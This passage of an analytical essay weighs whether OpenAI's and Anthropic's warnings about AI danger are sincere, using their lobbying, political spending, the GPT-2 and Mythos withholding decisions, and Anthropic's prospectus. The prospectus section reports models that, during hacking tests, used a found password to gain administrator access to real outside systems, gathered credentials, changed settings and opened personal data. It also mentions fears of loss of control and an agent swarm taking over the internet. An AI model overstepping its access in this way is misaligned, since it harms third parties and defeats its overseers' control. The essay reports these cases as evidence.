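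This does not rule out a subtler version of the regulation argument, that companies want rules they already follow to be imposed on their competitors. The safety plans that SB 1047 required resembled the ones Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already adopted voluntarily, as Anthropic pointed out in both letters. Making the plans compulsory would have required little change from those three and mainly burdened large developers that had not written one. Google and OpenAI opposed the bill anyway, so they evidently did not think this advantage was worth having.

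### OpenAI turns against prior approval

After the veto, OpenAI had a chance to ask for the federal law Kwon had said he preferred when it sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI plan in March 2025. It asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures, and in exchange offered a voluntary partnership in which companies would share their models with the federal government for testing.

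Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China. He told senators that requiring government approval to release a powerful model would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He also said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of state rules, and that he wanted a single, light-touch federal framework. About two years earlier, he had proposed an agency that would license powerful models and test them before release.

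Even if Altman meant his licence only for future systems, the time for it should have been getting closer, because AI had advanced a lot since GPT-4 and he was by then predicting superintelligence within a few years. His public estimate of the danger had fallen over the same period, which may be why he changed his mind. China's progress may have been another reason.

The House of Representatives passed a provision to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Amodei had campaigned publicly against it, arguing that it would prevent states from acting while Congress had no replacement for their laws.

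OpenAI eventually published its own federal framework in June 2026. It included evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports and a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's office for testing models. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a reviewer noted that most commentators had asked why OpenAI wrote the framework, and asked instead whether it would work. The reviewer concluded that the framework looks like a list of obligations but is a sequence, in which the most important requirements depend on other things that OpenAI had not spelled out. A company could propose such a plan sincerely, but the plan would also suit a company that expected slow first steps to delay the most important requirements.

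### Anthropic asks for more

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who report dangers. The state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own framework, but the law doesn't set a standard the framework has to meet. In its endorsement, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047. It said it would rather have federal rules but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill, and asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement.

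SB 53 contains much of what Anthropic had asked for the year before, including the 15-day deadline. Lansing correctly calls it "far weaker" than SB 1047. It is also weaker than what Amodei had told Newsom was essential. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish weak plans and risk only public disapproval, and he wanted liability or something similar to back it up. SB 53 has no such liability. Amodei has since said that in those years transparency and a few similar measures "felt like all that was possible".

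By June 2026, Amodei thought more regulation was possible. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing before release. He believed Anthropic's Mythos model had shown beyond doubt that the risks were real. He said he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because a law written too early might have forced companies to spend most of their effort on the wrong precautions.

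Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated offences. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. Congress could override state laws on these dangers only by passing a law at least as strong. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would also publish a risk report every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one.

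In 2024 Anthropic opposed most enforcement before harm, but in 2026 it called for a power to block models before harm. By then it was also one of the leaders and had more to gain from strict rules, so it is fair to suspect self-interest. But Amodei had forecast the change in August 2024, when he told Newsom that a prescriptive framework might make sense in as little as two or three years, once companies had learned which precautions worked. He gave aerospace as an example of an industry where such rules succeed, and he made his proposal modelled on aviation 22 months later. He may have written the forecast to make his reluctance in 2024 look better, but it was a commitment that he roughly kept.

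Amodei's November 2026 principles go further. According to Parekh, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government could stop a company from training or releasing a model that became too capable for its safeguards. Amodei would also legally limit how fast AI can improve itself, and he doesn't want compliance with the rules to protect companies from lawsuits. Lotz quotes him as writing that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to be stricter in most areas. Parekh calls the central idea something close to a licence to train. Altman had asked for nearly the same thing in 2023. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published one that also called for limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh found no role for the government in it and no means of enforcement.

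Some of Anthropic's requests do favour Anthropic. In June Amodei asked for tighter controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which would cost Nvidia sales and hold back Chinese developers while costing Anthropic almost nothing. He has a strategic reason, since he fears that dictatorships would use powerful AI to entrench themselves, but judging from the request alone, this is the kind of rule the regulation version predicts. His demand that developers secure their models' weights might also be hard to reconcile with publishing them.

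Anthropic has also lobbied less openly. Lansing cites a Politico report from October 2026 that the company was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress, under which the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing takes this as a sign that Anthropic wants to keep regulation in its own hands. The bill's threshold is also much higher than the one Amodei proposed publicly the following month, when he wanted regulators to be able to act before a danger was imminent. Perhaps the bill was a compromise that the company thought could pass. Still, because it is milder than Amodei's essays, it is a better guide to the regulation Anthropic expects to face. Karpf's question about the September essay, whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, applies even more to a bill that a company has drafted.

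### Political spending

Money linked to the two companies has gone to opposite sides. OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state regulation of AI, and reportedly promised another $25 million for 2026. Andreessen Horowitz is its other main backer. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who, as a New York legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI similar to SB 53. OpenAI as a company did not contribute to the committee. In 2017, Brockman had criticised AI experts who dismissed safety.

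Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. Amodei thanks one of the group's leaders, former congressman Brad Carson, for comments on his June essay. Meta has spent tens of millions of dollars on its own political committees, mostly to elect state politicians friendly to the industry.

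Anthropic's $20 million gift was large for politics but only about 0.2% of a year's revenue, at the rate of about $9 billion a year it was earning when 2025 ended. A company that wanted strict rules for selfish reasons could easily have afforded it. Brockman's gift is more informative, because it is hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI's leaders warned of catastrophe to get rules that would protect them from start-ups. If they had wanted such rules, they would not have paid to defeat the people writing them.

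### Why warn and then oppose the law?

The two companies' positions on American laws had diverged by the end of 2026.

| Law or proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed | Declined to support it, then leaned in favour |
| Overriding state AI laws, 2025 | Asked for relief from them | Campaigned against the ten-year ban |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
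| Federal rules, June 2026 | Evaluations and transparency reports | Compulsory testing and power to block release |
| Limits on the frontier, November 2026 | Shared limits, no government role named | Power to stop training |

OpenAI's lobbying is better evidence of what the company wanted than of whether its leaders feared AI, because people often oppose laws against dangers they believe in. Insincerity is the simplest explanation when a company warns about AI and then opposes a law on it, but the early record makes it unlikely that Altman never believed in the danger. Lovely writes in Obsolete that most of the industry does not want regulation, whatever it may have said, and that few of its arguments against SB 1047 survive scrutiny. He still thinks that some of the people building AI are genuinely afraid of it.

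A second explanation is that the company wanted weaker rules, or federal ones. The evidence suggests that OpenAI wanted weaker rules. Kwon's stated preference for federal law would have been convincing if OpenAI had then pressed for a binding federal law. Instead, it asked the next administration for a voluntary scheme, and Altman argued that no level of government should require approval before release. OpenAI did not publish a federal framework until nearly two years after Kwon's letter.

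The third explanation, that the company objected to the bill's design, fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI. Anthropic's July letter named particular sections and proposed alternatives, and the company viewed the bill more favorably when legislators adopted some of them. OpenAI's letter did neither. A company that objects only to a bill's design should become more favorable as the design improves, but OpenAI declared its opposition after the amendments that had partly won Anthropic over.

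These judgements count against OpenAI's consistency, but they give little support to the regulation version, because a company that seeks no binding rules is not using fear to obtain rules that favour it. A critic can reply that the aim was delay, and Altman's insistence in 2023 that licensing was for future models gives some support to this. Yet when OpenAI tried to weaken or stop laws in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington, it hardly used catastrophe as an argument. It told officials that its products were safe, that states lacked the expertise, and that China would catch up. Altman's warnings made this lobbying harder, because reporters and legislators kept quoting them back at his company. The record looks more like a case of convenient belief, since the leaders' enthusiasm for regulation faded as real laws came closer.

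Anthropic's support for strict rules is harder to interpret, because a sincere company and one seeking an advantage would both support them. Yandle's account of bootleggers suggests a test, which is whether a company backs a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals. SB 53 doesn't qualify, since it burdens every large lab about equally and mostly requires what Anthropic did already. The power to stop training might qualify, because it would fall first on whichever company had the most capable model, which in 2026 was often Anthropic, and could hold that company back while others caught up. But Amodei may expect Anthropic's safeguards to pass when other companies' fail, in which case the rule would help Anthropic. No legislature has adopted it, so supporting it has done Anthropic little harm so far. The amendments Anthropic requests if Congress takes up such a bill in 2027 will be better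 evidence.

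## Claims that a particular model was too dangerous to release

In June 2026, Amodei based part of his case for strict rules on one model, Anthropic's Mythos. People can check a claim about a model far sooner than a forecast of extinction. Outsiders can test the model, and competitors often build something as capable within months, so a leader who habitually exaggerates should eventually get caught.

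If a company withholds a model and nothing bad happens, we can't tell from that alone whether the danger was never there or withholding the model averted it. It helps to ask separately whether the model could do what the company said, whether it was as dangerous as the company said, and whether the publicity from withholding it was worth more to the company than the lost sales.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. In February 2019 OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and fakes, and automate spam, but it did not mention extinction.

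The announcement was more tentative than its reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that holding the model back would limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also reported that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar subjects, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI would probably have left out these failings if it had mainly wanted the model to sound frightening.

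Researchers disagreed about the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it. Some people had pointed out that society survived Photoshop, and the article replied that fake media had never been so easy to make. In May OpenAI moved to a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and giving the full model to selected partners. According to MIT Technology Review, the first public version was 8% of the full model's size and the second was about a quarter.

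OpenAI reported on the experiment after six months. It had found no malicious uses of the public versions and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Its partners had confirmed that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect. OpenAI released the full model that November, when it still had no strong evidence of misuse.

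GPT-2 could do roughly what OpenAI said it could, but the harm OpenAI warned about did not follow. People did misuse language models in every way OpenAI had listed, but several years later and mostly with better models.

OpenAI lost no revenue by withholding GPT-2, because it had no product to sell at the time. The decision brought attention, and the announcement ended by inviting people excited about language models to apply for jobs. By Spence's standard, withholding the model was a very weak signal that OpenAI believed its own warning, since an unconcerned company could have done the same.

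Critics still cite GPT-2 because it now looks primitive and because some of the same people made the next such announcement. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and went on to co-found Anthropic, which withheld Mythos. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes that decision as part of a long-running trend of executives holding off regulation by calling AI dangerous. But GPT-2 is a poor example of distraction from present harms, because OpenAI warned about fake news and spam, the sort of harm that critics wanted companies to discuss. OpenAI also thanked Ryan Calo for comments on a draft, and he later argued that the extinction statement was a distraction.

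### The Mythos announcement

Anthropic made a much bolder claim on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic warned that others would soon have similar models and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

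It did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. Nvidia was one of the eleven partners, although Huang later dismissed the industry's talk of cybersecurity as a way to create demand.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. Anthropic described a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published only a hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This is a sensible way to prove later that a finding existed without helping attackers now, but it can't show that the finding was correct.

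The announcement also gave no false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. Without that rate, readers couldn't judge how many of the "thousands" of flaws were real, because a careless program can quickly produce thousands of false alarms. A week later, the security firm VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of known flaws (CVEs) and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly credited Glasswing.

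The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the restriction on the day of the announcement. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws, and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

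### Could Mythos do what Anthropic said?

The best independent evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model itself. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, also Anthropic's, averaged 16.

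These results count against Schneier's view that Mythos was nothing special, but they are not decisive, because attacking a simulated network is a different task from finding unknown flaws in real software. Mozilla's experience is more relevant. In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Because Mozilla fixed the flaws, they are unlikely to have been invented for Anthropic's marketing.

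Anthropic also began to publish the missing rates. Outside security firms (and in a few cases Anthropic) had assessed 1,752 of the open-source software flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be as serious as Mythos had rated them. By November the firms had reviewed many more, and Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on its public dashboard.

| Open-source findings on 2 November 2026 | Number |
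|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |

The 94.2% is less impressive than it looks. It covers only a sixth of the candidates, and these are not a random sample because Anthropic prioritizes those that seem most serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the rate counts as correct both duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without any outside review.

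Maintainers have judged the findings less favorably than the firms have. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Disagreement over severity extends beyond curl. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated that among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated, the model's high severity ratings may be part of the reason.

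Even so, the claim of "thousands" roughly survives a harsh discount. Start with the 6,009 findings that the firms judged real and ignore every candidate they have not reviewed. Take away all 1,654 that Anthropic's ledger marks as duplicates and all 419 that it marks as withdrawn, then assume that only 51.3% of the rest are serious:

(6,009 − 1,654 − 419) × 0.513 ≈ 2,000

That rough figure covers only open-source software and comes after seven months of searching, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic already had thousands of serious flaws in April. But given that figure, it's very unlikely that the company made up the capability.

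### What the missing repairs mean

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has tracked Glasswing since April to find out whether its claims were "overhyped or grounded in reality". His harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September, although the company had added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws since then. Poireault reports that another 4,866 were with maintainers but not marked as fixed.

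Anthropic's own count of repairs, 629 on its dashboard, is almost three times as high. It includes any flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report, and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that the 217 are among them. VulnCheck's figure is therefore probably too low, and Garrity himself had found 442 CVEs that he could credit to Anthropic. On Anthropic's figures, maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws it reported. That is still low, but it is up from 6% (97 of 1,596) in May, according to figures copied from the same page in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

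The ledger also leaves out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws across the whole project by October, but outsiders can't check most of them. Cornelißen, who runs a small flaw-finding service himself, points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ends its review with an advertisement.

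A low repair rate is good evidence that Glasswing has helped defenders less than Anthropic hoped, but not that the danger was hype. An attacker with a similar model could find an unrepaired flaw again, so a long queue of real, unrepaired flaws increases the danger.

Garrity's better argument is that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. But Anthropic found these flaws and reported them privately so that maintainers could fix them before attackers exploited them. The low rate of exploitation is therefore weak evidence about what the same attackers would do if they had Mythos.

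AISI cautioned that no one was defending its simulated networks and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones. Anthropic's warning about national security goes beyond what this test can support.

Others did soon catch up, as predicted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI found both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded its forecast of how fast hacking ability would grow. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the end of June the US government had asked OpenAI, too, to limit a new model to vetted partners.

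### The release in June

Anthropic withheld this level of capability from the public for nine weeks. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters that send risky requests to a weaker model. It reserved Mythos 5, a version without some of the filters, for its partners. Eighteen days before the release, the company had written that no one, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for it. A critic can reasonably find that turnaround quick, but Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models like Mythos once it had better safeguards, and it says it doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch.

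Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreigners from using both models because of a report about Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the flaws in question were minor. The company later tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June.

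If AI companies warn of danger to increase sales, Anthropic should have welcomed as advertising an official ruling that its model threatened national security. Anthropic disputed the ruling, but the order had also stopped it from selling the model to anyone. The company emphasised the danger when it chose the restriction itself and played it down when the government imposed one. The two positions are compatible, because Mythos Preview lacked Fable's filters, but people who believed what suited them would also behave this way.

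### Publicity and lost sales

Mythos brought Anthropic enormous publicity, as both Schneier and Altman complained. But unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had paying customers who would have wanted the model, so delaying its release could have cost the company substantial revenue. As an illustration, if revenue was running at $40 billion a year that spring and an immediate release would have raised it by a tenth, nine weeks' delay would have cost about $700 million.

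Anthropic may also have given up much less revenue by restricting Mythos. When it launched Fable, it limited subscribers' access because it was unsure it had enough computing power to meet demand. If it was just as short of computing power in April, it could not have sold much more access to Mythos anyway. It promised partners up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. That looks much like a free trial for some of the world's largest software buyers. Fable later cost less than half as much, so Mythos may have been too expensive for most customers.

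The delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's delay was, but it is only moderately good evidence. Anthropic has since paused the general release of newer models too.

### From one model to extinction

A leader whose claims about a model turn out to be right deserves somewhat more trust on other subjects. Suppose such claims turn out roughly right 80% of the time when a sincere leader makes them and 40% of the time when an exaggerator does. One correct claim then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of sincerity, which raises the estimated probability that the leader is sincere from 50% to 67%. But two famous cases aren't a fair track record, which would include every such claim the companies have made, even the forgotten ones.

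Sincerity is also not enough to make a forecast reliable. Anthropic's staff could run Mythos and look at what it found, but nobody can do that with a system that might kill everyone, because it doesn't exist. For the forecast to come true, AI would have to become far more capable than Mythos, escape human control, get past any defences people had built by then, and go on to kill everybody. Mythos provides some evidence about the first step and a little about the second, since a system that is good at breaking into computers is harder to contain. It provides hardly any evidence about the other two.

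In both cases the company was more reliable about what its model could do than about what would happen next. OpenAI correctly reported that GPT-2 wrote convincing prose, but the misuse it feared didn't happen. Anthropic correctly reported that Mythos found serious flaws, but the harm it feared remains hard to measure. If that pattern holds generally, people should take the leaders' claims about rapid progress more seriously than their estimates of catastrophe, which depend mostly on predicting consequences.

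Leaders can make their larger warnings easier to check by predicting something sooner and more specific, as Amodei did when he warned about a swarm of agents taking over the internet. By September 2027, outsiders should be able to judge whether any swarm has come close to doing that. But he wrote only that it could happen, so he could still defend the warning if none has.

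## Warnings in the prospectus and actions that cost money

Amodei will lose little beyond some credibility if no swarm of agents comes close to taking over the internet by September 2027. He risks more by telling investors something false, because they can sue, and he gives up money by holding back a product that customers would buy. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus and then delayed its next model, so outsiders can compare its public warnings with what it told investors and with the sales it was willing to delay.

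### What the law asks of a prospectus

A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the prospectus misstates something important or misleads them by leaving something out. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the executives who sign the filing and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they took reasonable care to check it.

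Lawyers therefore disclose too much rather than too little. Hardly anyone reads the few lines that an unnecessary warning adds, but leaving out a necessary one could lead to a lawsuit over a sale that, in Anthropic's case, raised $81 billion. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's filing closely, describes such documents as mostly "repetitious boilerplate".

The law discourages some evasion. Courts have let shareholders sue Facebook and Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing something as a possibility when it had already happened. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, a company is generally not liable for a sincere opinion that proves wrong, but investors can sue if the company never held the opinion it stated.

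### What Anthropic told investors

Most of the headlines about the filing of 26 October 2026 came from one sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. Anthropic wrote that people inside the organisation, outside researchers, regulators and others had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. The sentence does not include a probability. It would also be true if every executive at Anthropic thought the danger was nonsense, because Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, had publicly raised this concern the month before.

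Anthropic described other dangers as its own view. It told investors that its safeguards against misuse were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", acknowledging that they had already failed at times. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its models were doing a growing share of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

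| Subject | What Anthropic's people said in public | What the company told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%; Hubinger put extinction within ten years above 10% | Some of its own people and many outsiders have raised the concern |
| Keeping control | Hubinger said there was no plan yet for superintelligence | Its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline |
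| Autonomous agents | Amodei said a swarm might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention |
| Biological weapons | Amodei said in 2023 that AI might soon help people make them | Its best models have already shown abilities that could help |

The filing goes further on weapons than Amodei's Senate testimony did, because some of what he forecast had happened by the time of the filing. It is much milder about extinction than he and Hubinger are elsewhere.

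Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. A company trying to make its models sound frightening would have had little reason to add this.

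### Comparison with other filings

Mills reports that Anthropic's risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, four and a half times Meta's 15,600, though Meta went public in 2012, when these filings were generally shorter. The second-longest risk factors, at 50,400 words, were from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Quantum computers aren't expected to cause a global catastrophe, so a company can evidently have a long list of risks without making a frightening product.

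SpaceX is a better comparison, because it owns xAI and Musk puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, against 93 out of 335 in Anthropic's. SpaceX warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes might produce explicit images and misinformation. Mills writes that Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. If so, SpaceX told investors less about catastrophe than Musk tells the public, and its lawyers accepted that. Legal caution alone therefore probably doesn't explain why Anthropic mentioned extinction, although SpaceX's filing also had to cover its rocket and satellite businesses.

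OpenAI's prospectus would be even more useful, but it remains confidential. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had submitted a draft but had not decided when to sell shares, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Altman later ruled out a sale that year. The two companies use different law firms, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). If OpenAI's lawyers eventually write much the same sentence about extinction, despite Altman's years of reassurance, the warning will look more like a legal convention than a statement of belief.

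TechCrunch reported a small part of a pitch deck that Anthropic showed private investors in 2023. In the deck, Anthropic promised a model ten times as capable as the best then available and predicted that such models could automate large parts of the economy. It also claimed that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anthropic emphasized power and speed in the reported passages and did not mention extinction. This counts slightly against the idea that the company raised money by frightening people, but the rest of the deck may mention it.

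In its operating agreement, OpenAI gave early investors an unusual warning to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The warning protected OpenAI if the investors lost everything, and it was also an extraordinary boast about the product.

### Belief or legal protection?

Shortly after Hubinger's remarks, the website The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years, but that the company's officers and directors would now have to sign a document about it. On this view, a warning in the prospectus is far more credible than one in an essay, because the people who signed it could end up in court.

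Anthropic's warning about extinction in its prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity, because almost any well-advised company in its position would have included one. Leaving the danger out would have been riskier than mentioning it, because after Hubinger's post any disappointed shareholder would have had an obvious complaint. Suppose a sincere company would have mentioned the danger with 95% probability and an exaggerating one with 85%. Mentioning it then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of sincerity, which raises a 50% estimate that the company is sincere to 53%. Omitting it would have favoured exaggeration by 3 to 1 and lowered the same estimate to 25%.

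The prospectus's mention of existential risks would be better evidence if Anthropic had written it before its staff caused public alarm. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported the wording on 29 September, almost three weeks after Hubinger's post, but the company had submitted its first draft on 1 June. Companies have to publish their confidential drafts before they start marketing the shares, so anyone can check whether the June draft already contained the sentence.

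Anthropic's choice of words is more informative. Hubinger had already written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but in the prospectus Anthropic attributed the concern to unnamed people. A court could make its executives hand over emails showing what they really thought, so stating the belief as the company's own would have been fairly safe if they held it and dangerous if they didn't. Such a statement would therefore have been some evidence that they were sincere.

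Anthropic may have made this retreat because it didn't want to frighten investors. Deliberate exaggeration would also explain it, as would the fact that a large company has no single opinion about extinction, but both seem less likely because Mowshowitz found the same tone elsewhere in the filing. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

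The founders' letter to investors weakens the claim that AI leaders warn of catastrophe to sell shares. If warnings helped to do that, the letter was the place to stress them. The founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", but the company made its grandest claims about the benefits. It predicted that AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet had. The company could therefore show investors how powerful its product was without telling them it might kill people.

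### What Anthropic gave up in November

The training delay that Anthropic revealed on 30 November was one of several measures that no law required. It applied to pretraining, the initial stage, and would last longer than six weeks if the company's safety work had not progressed enough by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building its models to safety and security work. Dozens had already moved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using that model for research into making AI more capable.

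By Spence's standard, these measures are good evidence of fear only if a company that wasn't afraid would have found them too expensive. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's account, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised that by a tenth, the delay would cost about $775 million, less than 1% of the $131 billion the company had on hand before the share sale. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

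METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, Anthropic would still advance nearly 1.8 times as fast as it had a year earlier.

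The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Critics can fairly argue from this estimate that the delay does little to protect the public. But the estimate does not measure what the delay costs Anthropic, which is what matters for judging motives. A late product can lose a company hundreds of millions of dollars while research towards dangerous systems continues almost as before.

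The delay gives Anthropic time for work that would also benefit a company with no fear of catastrophe. For example, Anthropic wants to make its model weights, which are among its most valuable property, harder to steal. One of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether the delay was real, since the company might simply have finished pretraining some models and be ready for the later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a blatant pretence. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic may be able to determine whether the delay is real.

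Of the four measures, moving the staff is probably the best signal that the warnings are sincere. The earlier transfers were indefinite, and people who know how to train frontier models are scarce, so Anthropic loses work that would have helped it compete. It recovers some of that loss because alignment work also includes making models follow customers' instructions.

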